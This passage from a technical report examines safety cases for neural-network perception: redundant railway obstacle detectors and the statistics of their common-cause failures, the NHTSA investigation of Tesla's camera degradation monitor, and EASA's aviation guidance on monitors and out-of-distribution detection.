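With a majority vote, the failure rate would be about six times the tolerable rate, so the argument needs the strict rule. Under that rule, more than a fifth of the images of a clear track would trigger the brakes. A real system would probably brake only after several images in a row gave the same result, which would reduce false alarms but also change the probability of a miss. The hazard calculation does not cover this case.

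The design tolerates poor channels. If all six were independent, the system would still meet the limit even if each missed one obstacle in ten. Developers therefore do not have to prove that a network is extremely reliable, which would take more testing than is practical.

### Testing the network by its internal classes

The simplest way to check the 4% is to show the network randomly chosen images and count its misses. Peleska and colleagues calculate that this takes about 368,000 images for a margin of 0.1 percentage points at 99.9% confidence. They object that nobody could tell whether those images had exercised the whole network. Images that look different to a person may be processed along the same path through its layers, and a set chosen by human categories of obstacle may leave other paths untested.

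They therefore divide the possible images into classes according to the network's behaviour. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network's output changing along the way. For example, the network might keep labelling a picture of a car on the track an "obstacle" as the picture slowly brightens, so the dark and bright versions share a class. The car and a fallen tree are in different classes if every gradual change from one to the other passes through images that the network labels clear. To find the classes, the researchers approximate the network's layers by smooth functions and look for paths between images along which the output stays constant.

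They also separate the classes by what the image really shows. Some classes then contain only missed obstacles, such as people on the track whom the network overlooks. The residual error probability is

p ≈ (sum of pᵢ over all classes of missed obstacles) + pᵤ

where pᵢ is the probability that a random image falls into class i, and pᵤ the probability that it falls into a class nobody has found. Counting every image in an unknown class as a miss is a cautious choice.

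The tests have to reach every known class. How many random images this takes is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many draws a collector needs to get every coupon at least once. With six equally likely coupons, the answer is 14.7 on average. For ℓ classes with unequal probabilities it is

E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × … × (1 − e^(−p_ℓ x))] dx

Peleska and colleagues work through an example with ten types of obstacle, of which at most two appear together, giving 55 combinations. They assume three classes of missed obstacles for each combination, which makes 165 classes of misses, and another 165 classes of false alarms. If misses make up 2% of all images, each class of misses has a probability of about 0.012%. Seeing every class then takes 52,617 images on average. To be safe, they use batches of 90,000 images and require each batch to include every class.

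Five batches, or 450,000 images, give five estimates of the miss probability. With w batches, the upper confidence limit is

mean + t × s/√w

where s is the standard deviation between batches and t comes from Student's distribution, which allows for the small number of batches. In the example, the mean is 2.0%, s is 0.025 percentage points and t is 7.173, so the limit is about 2.1% at 99.9% confidence. Half of the images contain an obstacle, so 2% of all images means that the network misses 4% of obstacles, the figure in the hazard calculation. If only a tenth of the images had contained an obstacle, the same 2% would have meant missing one obstacle in five.

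To put an upper limit on pᵤ, they simulate the tests with one extra class. In the simulation, a class with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appeared in every batch, while one with a probability of 1 in 100,000 was absent from one batch in five. They conclude that any class the tests missed has a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. This is reasonable, since the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 150,000 for all unknown classes together, at 95% confidence. pᵤ is a missing mass, calculated over the network's classes instead of kinds of trip.

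The classes are meant to support the claim that the tests exercised the whole network. They do not tighten the confidence limit, because 450,000 images without classes would give about the same limit. How well this works on a real network is unknown, because the researchers invented the numbers in the example and call them fictitious. The number of images needed depends heavily on the number of classes. With 300 classes per combination instead of three, a batch would need about nine million images on average.

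### Why multiplication needs independence

The probability that two channels both fail is the probability that the first fails, times the probability that the second fails when the first has failed. Engineers can replace the second factor with the second channel's ordinary failure rate only if the channels are independent.

If two independent channels each fail once in 1,000 cases, they fail together once in a million. But suppose a tenth of each channel's failures have a shared cause, such as fog. That cause alone makes them fail together once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often. Improving the channels in clear weather would then hardly reduce the rate of double failures, since coincidental ones make up less than 1% of the total.

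The effect is far larger with six channels. The next table keeps each channel's miss probability at 4% and varies the share of misses whose cause affects all six channels.

| Share of misses common to all six channels | Obstacles missed | Hazard rate per hour | Relative to the tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 244 million | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.003 times |
| 0.001% | 1 in 2.5 million | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.3 times |
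| 0.1% | 1 in 25,000 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 33 times |
| 1% | 1 in 2,500 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 330 times |
| 10% | 1 in 250 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,300 times |

The system exceeds the tolerable rate if more than about one miss in 33,000 has a cause common to all six channels. If one miss in ten has such a cause, three modules together perform worse than the calculated performance of one.

Dependence inside a module raises the hazard rate much less than dependence between modules. If the two channels of each module shared a tenth of their misses but the three modules were independent, the hazard rate would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, still well within the limit. However, the independence test in step 3 compares only the two channels of one module. Gleirscher and colleagues rely on different training and different software to make the three modules independent.

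Channels can also fail together without any single event such as fog, because some obstacles are harder to see than others. Suppose each channel misses 1% of obstacles by day and 31% by night, and a tenth of obstacles appear at night. The average miss rate is still 4%. Even if the channels failed independently of one another both by day and by night, all six would miss about 1 obstacle in 11,000, which is 74 times the tolerable rate. Cao and colleagues counted misses shared by camera and lidar, which suggest that real detectors behave somewhat like this.

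### How the assessment treats common causes

Gleirscher and colleagues accept that fog, snow and sandstorms can affect every camera at once. They expect the channels to detect this, because dense fog produces a series of identical images without discernible shapes, and snow or sand produces something like random noise. At least one channel in a module should then report a fault, and the train makes an emergency stop. They therefore require independence only when the images are not visibly degraded.

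This is plausible for dense fog but less so for haze. A freight train braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 800 metres to stop from 120 km/h. Haze might hide a person until the train is 400 metres away while the nearby track stays sharp. No channel would then receive a blank image, and all six would detect the person too late. The runway image monitor had a similar weakness with frosted blur.

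For the remaining images, a program identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's result, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two channels' pixels are statistically related. For example, one channel might recognise a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. If the test detects a relation, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. If it detects none, Gleirscher and colleagues infer that the channels also make mistakes independently.

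That inference is the weakest step in the argument. A car at dusk may have dark wheels and a dark grille, so two channels that rely on different parts of the car can still both miss it. The test could also reject a good pair of channels, since both should be using pixels from wherever the obstacle is.

Counting the obstacles that both channels miss would be more direct. If each channel misses 4% and their misses are independent, 16 joint misses would be expected among 10,000 obstacles, which is enough to reveal strong dependence. This approach is much harder for the whole system. To show at 95% confidence that the system meets the tolerable rate, developers would need about 2.5 million separate obstacles, with none missed by all six channels. A single train encountering two obstacles a day would take about 3,400 years to reach that number.

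Railway standards also limit when failure rates can be multiplied. EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related signalling electronics, accepts redundancy as an argument only against random hardware faults, such as a component burning out. A trained network's mistakes are systematic, because the same image produces the same miss every time. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge this and turn to ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that allows for imperfect learning. Because UL 4600 contains no numerical limits for the safety integrity levels, they take their target from the railway standards and use UL 4600 only to justify counting on redundancy.

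Adding radar or lidar would make the channels more different from each other, and Gleirscher and colleagues suggest this as a further improvement. In one passage, Peleska and colleagues call a combination of several sensor technologies necessary, although their report repeats the claim that cameras alone can meet the limit.

### Whether the test images represent the railway

The method assumes there is a large database of obstacles on tracks and a way to pick independent images from it. If the database contains no images of snow, the tests can cover every class in it and still not include a person in a snow-covered cutting. The limit on unknown classes would not reveal this gap either.

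No public collection of real railway obstacles existed when Peleska and colleagues wrote their report in 2023. They planned to start with a new German set of railway sensor data, and expected that developers would have to alter and synthesise images extensively even after real obstacle data became available. However, altered versions of one photograph are not independent examples of obstacles. Half of the 450,000 images in their example show obstacles. If each of these came from a separate encounter, 300 trains that each met two obstacles a day would need about a year to record them.

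The developer has to show that the images are representative. Under ANSI/UL 4600, a safety case has to specify the operational design domain (ODD), including its situations and environmental conditions, and show how the system controls the hazards in each. Reaching every class inside the network cannot replace this evidence, because it concerns the network rather than the railway. The assumed rate of two obstacles or degraded images a day also needs support from real operation, because the hazard rate rises in proportion to it.

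### Rail projects in 2025

*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes a later German project, safe.trAIn, which built an example safety case for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. The project worked through 22 known problems with learned systems, such as inaccurate labels and poor robustness, instead of multiplying failure rates. For each problem, engineers define requirements they can check, then collect evidence. Experts often have to choose the thresholds, and Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that such lists of problems may be incomplete.

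The project found suitable methods for many of the problems but could not show that it had solved all of them. Two gaps directly affect the freight-train argument. The project could not demonstrate that results on synthetic images carry over to real ones, which matters if most test images are synthetic. It also could not demonstrate reliability in rare and difficult cases, where several channels are most likely to fail together. Zeller and Schnitzer say that demonstrating this would require a dependable way to detect scenarios absent from the training data. The project did not address the network's uncertainty and had not yet applied monitors for changes in the data over time. It dismissed changes in the obstacles themselves, reasoning that humans will not evolve during a train's lifetime, but people's clothes and vehicles will change in that time.

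Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025), in a report for the German standards body DIN, call conventional automation insufficient for safe obstacle detection on driverless trains. This does not refute the freight-train design, whose conventional channels need to find only 96% of obstacles. But if they cannot reach 96%, developers would have to use a second neural network in each module, which would make shared mistakes more likely.

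*New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (International Union of Railways, 2025) proposes an approach that avoids the need for a very low failure rate in the network. The network checks whether the track is free and must supply a justification with each result, and a separate safety controller verifies that justification. The safety argument then depends mainly on the controller, which engineers can analyse by conventional means. The approach works only if a valid justification rules out an obstacle.

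Better data may come from projects such as the one described in Europe's Rail's *Development of Data Factory toolchain and perform ML AI model training* (2025), which covers tools for preparing railway data and training object detectors. Zeller and Schnitzer also recommend running a detector in shadow mode, where it processes images during normal service but does not control the train. With six channels in shadow mode and a driver who notes every obstacle, a railway could count how often several channels miss the same one. A fleet of 1,000 trains that each met two obstacles a day would encounter 2.5 million obstacles in less than three and a half years.

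## Tesla's camera degradation detection and the US investigation

Tesla has had a monitor for its cameras on public roads since 2021, whereas the freight-train detector is still only a design. The monitor is part of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. FSD senses the road only through cameras. The monitor, called the degradation detection system, is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs their view and alert the driver. Since October 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating whether FSD copes with such conditions.

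### From radar and cameras to cameras alone

Tesla's driver assistance originally used radar as well as cameras. In mid-2021 the company began moving to cameras alone and sent the degradation detection system to new and existing cars as a software update, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). This removed a sensor whose readings could have contradicted the cameras, as the radar's did at first in the simulated deer crossing. The monitor now has to detect camera degradation from the camera images alone.

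Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that radar had begun to add more noise than information. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said he dropped radar because no such radar existed at the time. Even if he was right about the radars of 2021, his argument concerns overall performance, and a radar that made the system slightly worse on most days could still be the only sensor that works in fog.

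On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla submitted its crash report to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and started developing an update to the monitor the next day. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles because of this crash and three others in sun glare, fog or airborne dust (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). On 18 March 2026, with nine crashes on its list, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. This is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall.

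In 2024 NHTSA asked whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026 the alleged defect had shifted to the degradation detection system, and NHTSA was asking whether that system recognised poor visibility and warned the driver.

### Missing and late alerts

The nine crashes caused one death and one injury. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, again with no detection or with an alert too late for the driver to react. In each of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the monitor and the perception module failed together.

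Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle, and the driver takes two seconds to react to an alert and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car covers 60 metres before braking begins and another 64 metres while stopping, so the alert has to come at least 4.1 seconds before the car would otherwise reach the vehicle. With three seconds' warning, the car hits the vehicle at about 79 km/h, and with one second's warning it hits before the driver has begun to brake.

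In fog that hides everything beyond 100 metres, even an alert given as soon as an obstacle becomes visible is too late for this driver. The monitor therefore has to react to the fog itself, before an obstacle appears.

NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that a car's own equipment can counter, such as ordinary rain with wipers or darkness with headlights. The agency describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common during driving. These crashes are therefore poor examples of the heavy tail, since any list of normal driving conditions would include low sun. But a dataset with many images of low sun may still lack some forms of it, such as glare through a dusty windscreen. The published findings don't show whether the monitor lacked examples, had too strict an alarm threshold, or detected the condition but alerted the driver too late.

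Tesla concluded that the update it began developing in June 2024 may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weak result because an earlier alert can still come too late to prevent a crash. The sample is also small. Even if the nine were a random sample of such crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the share affected would be about 7% to 70%. The test may also have favoured the update, because Tesla made changes in response to known crashes.

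In its opening document for the engineering analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA says the data raise concerns about the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated" and lists six more recent incidents to examine. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla also said in April 2025 that it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates performance loss in glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results. Even a camera that works perfectly in glare cannot recover details that fog or dust has hidden.

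### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 requests. Together they cover nearly everything needed to judge a monitor. The table shows the most relevant ones.

| NHTSA's request | What the answer could show |
|---|---|
| Number of training, validation and test examples with fog, glare or airborne dust | Whether the data contains the conditions of the crashes |
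| Ten random training examples of each condition that triggers the monitor | What Tesla's labels mean in practice |
| The alarm threshold, with dates and reasons for any change | Whether Tesla traded misses for fewer false alarms |
| Counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences | The miss rate and the false alarm rate |
| Time from the first obscured view to recognition, and from recognition to the alert | Whether a driver has time to react |
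| Distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | How much the perception module loses in each condition |
| Conditions that the system cannot recognise | Gaps that Tesla knows about |
| Monthly mileage with FSD and in other driving modes | How much driving the crashes should be compared with |

NHTSA asks for the datasets, thresholds and counts separately for two versions of the monitor, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The answers would allow a comparison if Tesla tested both on the same data. NHTSA also asks how Tesla defines "regressions", a measure that appears often in its internal documents, and whether the formula has changed. If it has, an apparent improvement between software versions could come from the new formula.

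The four counts are less informative unless Tesla also states what qualifies as a correct alarm. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm in 95 out of 100 episodes of glare, but 30 of those alarms leave the driver too little time to react. The miss rate is 5% if any alarm qualifies and 35% if only a timely one does. Tesla's answers to the requests for time intervals could reveal this difference, especially since NHTSA also asks for the time between the last visibility alert and the impact in each crash.

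The number of examples has a similar weakness, because NHTSA does not ask how many separate drives they come from. The ten examples per condition could give a hint, but they come from conditions that already trigger the monitor, so they would not reveal a kind of haze that nobody has labelled.

The request about unrecognisable conditions bears most directly on coverage. Tesla can answer it only with conditions its engineers have thought of or encountered, and NHTSA's list of fog, glare and airborne dust comes from past crashes.

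### Pressure from false alarms

NHTSA also asks how Tesla has balanced misses against false alarms. For every update since April 2023 meant to reduce needless braking or slowing related to poor visibility, it asks what Tesla changed, such as the threshold, dataset or labels, and whether the change made misses more common. With enough recorded failures, conformal prediction could limit the share of failures that are missed, but it would not limit false alarms.

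A separate investigation shows how strongly drivers react to false alarms. In February 2022 NHTSA began examining sudden braking, which drivers called "phantom braking", in 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. The investigation covered cruise control, Autopilot (Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system) and FSD, not the degradation detection system. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), cars on fast roads typically slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds with nothing ahead of them, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, or one for every 27 cars, but no collisions.

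Tesla released two updates in early 2022 that targeted the problem. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case in a document dated 29 June 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said the closure was not a finding that no defect exists. Complaints had also risen with news coverage, so their number reflected public attention as well as braking. The document gives no figures on missed obstacles, so it provides no evidence on whether the updates made the software slower to react to real ones.

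Some of Tesla's data in that case matched the timing of its switch from radar and cameras to cameras only. This fits badly with Musk's argument that radar mainly added noise, although timing alone doesn't show that removing the radar caused the braking.

The two investigations cover different faults and partly different cars, but the contrast between about 25,900 reports and nine is still informative. A driver whose car brakes for a shadow notices immediately and may complain, while one whose monitor overlooks a fog bank usually drives out of it without knowing that anything went wrong. A company that learns from complaints will therefore hear far more about false alarms than about misses, which gives it a reason to relax the threshold even if misses are more dangerous.

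However, false alarms are not always harmless. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops from its reports, so it is unclear whether a false alarm contributed to either one.

A company can also make false alarms less annoying without changing the threshold. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's reasons, which are not public, and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. Startling drivers less often might keep them from ignoring every alert, but a driver who is looking out of the side window will miss an alert that has no chime.

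Counts of hits and misses cannot show this effect, because the software raises the same alarms as before. Suppose the monitor detects 90% of dangerous episodes in time. If drivers notice 95% of its alerts, they are warned in about 86% of the episodes. If they notice only 60%, this falls to 54%, although the monitor's miss rate is still 10%.

Tesla's second monitor is a cabin camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Digital Trends notes that, according to Tesla's manual, this check does not work in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Drivers tend to put on sunglasses in low sun, which is also when glare is most likely to affect the road cameras. The two monitors may therefore fail together more often than their separate failure rates suggest.

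A robotaxi has no driver to alert, so it has to respond to an alarm by slowing down, stopping or calling for remote help, and every false alarm directly disrupts traffic. In May 2025, before Tesla launched its paid service in Austin, NHTSA asked the company how its robotaxis would react to poor visibility (Sowetan, *US agency asks Tesla to answer questions on Texas robotaxi plan*, 2025).

### Crashes missing from the data

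The nine crashes cannot be used to calculate the monitor's miss rate, because when the monitor raises a timely alarm and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash and no report. Suppose cars using FSD meet dangerous glare a million times, the monitor misses 1% of these episodes, and one miss in a thousand ends in a crash. NHTSA would receive ten reports, all from episodes the monitor missed. A monitor that missed 10% would produce the same number of reports if the cars had met glare only 100,000 times. Distinguishing these cases requires the number of glare episodes, which is not public.

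There were probably more than nine such crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labels prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. A search for low-visibility crashes also depends on a record that visibility was low. If the search relied on the monitor's signal, it would miss crashes in which the monitor had failed to detect the poor visibility. NHTSA's definition for the July 2026 request explicitly includes poor visibility that investigators identify only afterwards, while the definition in its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) mentioned only detection by the car and allegations by consumers.

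Crash reports can also arrive late. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

Two US senators critical of Tesla, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, listed further gaps in a June 2026 letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). A severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the data, so data from the worst crashes is among the easiest to lose. Tesla's published safety statistics count a crash as an FSD crash only if FSD was active within five seconds of it, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver responds to an alert by taking control eight seconds before impact, NHTSA's order covers the crash, but Tesla's statistics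 don't count it as an FSD crash.

None of this gives a crash rate. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes of Teslas with driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. Without the miles driven, we cannot tell from this number whether the system had become more dangerous or people were using it more. NHTSA warns that its crash data do not account for the number of vehicles or the distance they travel, and that manufacturers whose cars transmit data automatically can report more quickly and fully than others. Comparing manufacturers could therefore be unfair to Tesla.

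NHTSA could use the mileage figures it has requested to calculate crashes per mile driven with FSD. To calculate a rate for fog or glare, it would also need the distance driven in those conditions. Tesla could estimate that distance from the monitor's records, but these omit the episodes the monitor missed. An independent estimate would have to come from weather data or from people reviewing a random sample of video.

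### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla's main position is that the driver is responsible. In a briefing in April 2024, it told NHTSA that FSD does not make a car autonomous and that drivers must stay vigilant and in full control. On this view, the degradation alert helps a driver who should already have noticed the fog. Tesla's position also leaves drivers to choose the conditions in which they use FSD, and NHTSA suspected in 2024 that drivers in the first four crashes may not have known that this choice was theirs.

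NHTSA objects that Tesla's publicity conflicts with that message. In its July request, the agency quotes Tesla's statement that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's that it "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether each is accurate. If drivers believe such claims, they have less reason to take over before an alert appears, so safety depends more on the alert.

NHTSA also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public, but Electrek, guessing from the title, expects it to show that radar detects dangers that cameras miss.

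Tesla's degradation detection algorithm is not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), which covers data on eight incidents, Tesla argues that publication would harm the company by revealing how its software works and what data its cars record. One earlier answer is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). When Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* appeared, nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file were fully redacted or contained requests for redaction. Commercial secrecy is a legitimate interest, but it prevents outside researchers from checking the monitor's error rates or repeating Tesla's analysis of the nine crashes.

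Tesla's answers to the July request were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on individual crashes, driver alerts, needless braking and "Radar Saves Us". The August deadline still applied to the requests for training data, thresholds, error counts and the algorithm. As of early December 2026, neither Tesla's answers nor any decision by NHTSA was public. NHTSA has not established a defect. US regulators mostly examine such systems after they are on the road, so drivers can keep using FSD while the analysis continues.

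## What aviation and road-safety rules accept from a monitor

Tesla's customers could use its monitor while NHTSA was still asking how often the monitor failed. An aircraft manufacturer has to answer such questions before a design enters service, because an aviation authority must approve it first. In Europe that authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which published its first plan for approving systems with neural networks in 2020. A monitor can support an application by catching the network's errors within the conditions for which evidence exists, or by keeping the network inside those conditions, which is far easier to prove.

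### What EASA asks for

Aviation engineers calculate failure probabilities for hardware but not for conventional software. They develop software under a process that is stricter when errors would have worse consequences, and aviation authorities accept that a strict enough process makes errors unlikely enough. A trained network doesn't fit this process, because its behaviour comes from data and not from requirements that a programmer followed. In its March 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA therefore extends the process to data and training. It also asks developers to choose performance measures that give an empirical probability for each type of failure that matters for safety, and says the risk should be no higher than with an equivalent conventional system.

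The guidance covers systems that assist people or act under their oversight, provided that the network stops learning before approval. Developers describe the whole system's operating conditions in an operational domain, such as "daytime approaches to paved runways". For the learned component, they write a more detailed ODD that adds whatever affects its input, such as the height of the sun or the angle of the camera.

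EASA intends the operational design domain (ODD) to guide both the choice of training data and the monitoring in flight, so leaving a condition out of it harms both. If developers forget that a wet runway reflects the sky and leave wetness out of the ODD, their data can look complete without any wet runways, and the monitor will have no wetness limit to check.

The data should be complete, covering the whole ODD, and representative, containing conditions in roughly the proportions of real operation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA does not prescribe tools or processes for showing this. EASA did commission a study of possible methods, *MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues. The study drew on more than 80 publications and tools and tested the most promising methods, with the last tests using aviation data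 such as photographs of aircraft damage and the tables of a collision-avoidance system for drones.

Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, but no method they tested could isolate even some of them. On recordings of air traffic controllers' speech, the methods gave no helpful results. They still consider such methods useful for structuring an assessment, as long as experts interpret the output. A manufacturer therefore cannot use a coverage percentage to prove to EASA that its data are complete and representative. It has to make a persuasive argument, which experts may dispute.

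In operation, developers have to supervise the environmental conditions and check whether they match the training distribution, according to Torens and Gupta (2025). A single landing can show that a value is out of range, but detecting a change in proportions takes a series of landings. Suppose 10% of the recorded landings took place at night and an airline now makes half of its landings at night. Each landing is still within range, but a rule that raises an alarm if at least 7 out of 20 landings take place at night would detect the change with a probability of 94%. If the share were still 10%, the rule would raise a false alarm for only 0.2% of groups of 20. This count would reveal the kind of shift that tripled the failure rate in the earlier day and night example, but it works only for conditions that somebody thought to record.

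The guidance is not law, but EASA can make it binding for a particular project. EASA's special condition *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), which is based on the rules for small aeroplanes, requires applicants to show compliance with every applicable objective in the guidance's first version.

EASA is still preparing general rules for AI in aviation. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act, and it took comments until March 2026. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not yet published its responses in September, nor a second proposal with requirements for individual areas of aviation. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, dates this phase from 2024 to 2027. In June 2026 EASA also opened a ten-week comment period on a third version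 of its guidance, which extends to systems that act with little or no human intervention.

In a September paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions for applicants, including whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions" and how they will detect drifting data after deployment. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

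### A camera that looks for other aircraft

EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, worked through one monitored system in detail from July 2020 to May 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the result. The system uses a camera to find other aircraft. A neural network draws boxes around them in each image, and a conventional tracking program connects the boxes over time. The task can be very hard, since a distant helicopter may occupy a single pixel in a 12-megapixel image.

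The network's test results apply in flight only if the images there come from the same distribution as the test images. Cima and colleagues therefore treat OOD detection as essential to the safety argument and not as an optional extra. They propose checks on three kinds of information:

- flight conditions such as altitude, speed, location and time of day
- image properties such as brightness, contrast and entropy
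- a learned summary of the image, for example from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it

They recommend measuring image properties in separate parts of the picture as well as overall, because an aircraft can disappear in a dark patch of an otherwise well-lit image.

All these checks reduce an image to a small set of numbers. If the numbers have the wrong distribution, so do the images, but the images can have the wrong distribution even when the numbers do not, as with the frosted runway pictures. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to quantify how likely the monitor is to accept an unfamiliar image, because the network's performance guarantees do not apply to such images. This probability resembles a miss rate and is as hard to obtain.

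The tracking program can correct some errors that a monitor doesn't catch. Suppose the network misses an aircraft in 10% of images and the tracker needs at least one detection in five images. If the misses are independent, the tracker fails once in 100,000 cases. But if the network always misses one type of aircraft in ten and never misses the others, the tracker fails in one case out of ten. Cima and colleagues expect such runs of errors where training data is scarce or the task is unusually hard, so they ask developers to look for regions where the network performs poorly despite a good average.

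The safety assessment then rates each failure by its consequences. In the table, a "threat" is another aircraft on a collision course.

| Loss of traffic detection | With a pilot | Without a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| Reported, threat present | Minor | Hazardous |
| Not reported, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Not reported, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

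An alarm turns an unreported failure, in the lower half of the table, into a reported one, in the upper half. European guidance for large aeroplanes allows Minor failures about once in 1,000 flight hours, Major ones once in 100,000, Hazardous ones once in 10 million and Catastrophic ones once in a billion. Much of the benefit of an alarm comes from having a pilot who can look out of the window. When a threat is present, these limits allow reported failures to be 10,000 times as frequent as unreported ones if there is a pilot, but only 100 times if there is none.

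The ratings depend on pilots staying as watchful as they would be without the system. Tesla similarly requires its drivers to stay watchful. Airline pilots have far more training, but they can also come to rely on a system that is nearly always right. If they do, an unreported failure is more dangerous than its rating indicates.

Cima and colleagues also rate false alarms. They classify the failure as Major if the system keeps operating below 300 feet, where traffic on the ground could trigger alerts during take-off or landing. Switching the system off near the ground prevents these alerts, but if it wrongly stayed off at higher altitude, it would give no warning of real traffic.

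### Why a monitor does not lower the requirements for the network

One popular design surrounds a largely unproven network with trusted components. A monitor watches the network and, if something looks wrong, a switch transfers control to a simple backup. ASTM, an international standards body, described this design for drones in its 2017 standard F3269. EASA does not accept that version as a way to show compliance, and Cima and colleagues give several reasons for caution.

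The backup may be the hardest part to build. A taxiing aircraft can brake to a stop, but stopping on a runway is dangerous. A monitor may also have to be as complex as the network it checks in order to recognise danger. If so, they argue, engineers would do better to put the extra complexity into the network's side of the system. Switching to the backup can also introduce unexpected behaviour. Even a perfect monitor would only report each failure, and would not ensure that the network does its job.

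They conclude that the network, the tracker and the OOD monitor together need a high development assurance level, which specifies how strict the development process must be. Adding an outer monitor and backup should not lower this level, although they leave open whether future work might find a way to give credit for an outer monitor. The public version omits the fault tree and the assigned levels because they are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much the OOD monitor contributes to the result.

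The objection about complexity is strongest for traffic detection, where a monitor would itself have to find an aircraft to recognise that the perception system had missed it. The objection is weaker where checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, finding the four corners of a runway takes a neural network, but a short calculation can test whether they fit the runway's known dimensions.

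EASA has continued to work on certification projects of this kind. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said the agency might certify an AI-based traffic detection system early in 2026 and that safety assessment would continue while the system was in service.

### The delayed industry standard

Manufacturers also need an agreed way to meet EASA's objectives. SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, formed a joint committee for this in 2019. Their standard, ARP6983/ED-324, covers the development of aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation regulator, gave June 2026 as the target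 for publication.

The committee missed that date. In late October 2026, its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Companion documents with supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027. The draft is not freely available and its requirements for monitors may still change, so a manufacturer cannot yet cite an agreed industry rule for how much a monitor counts.

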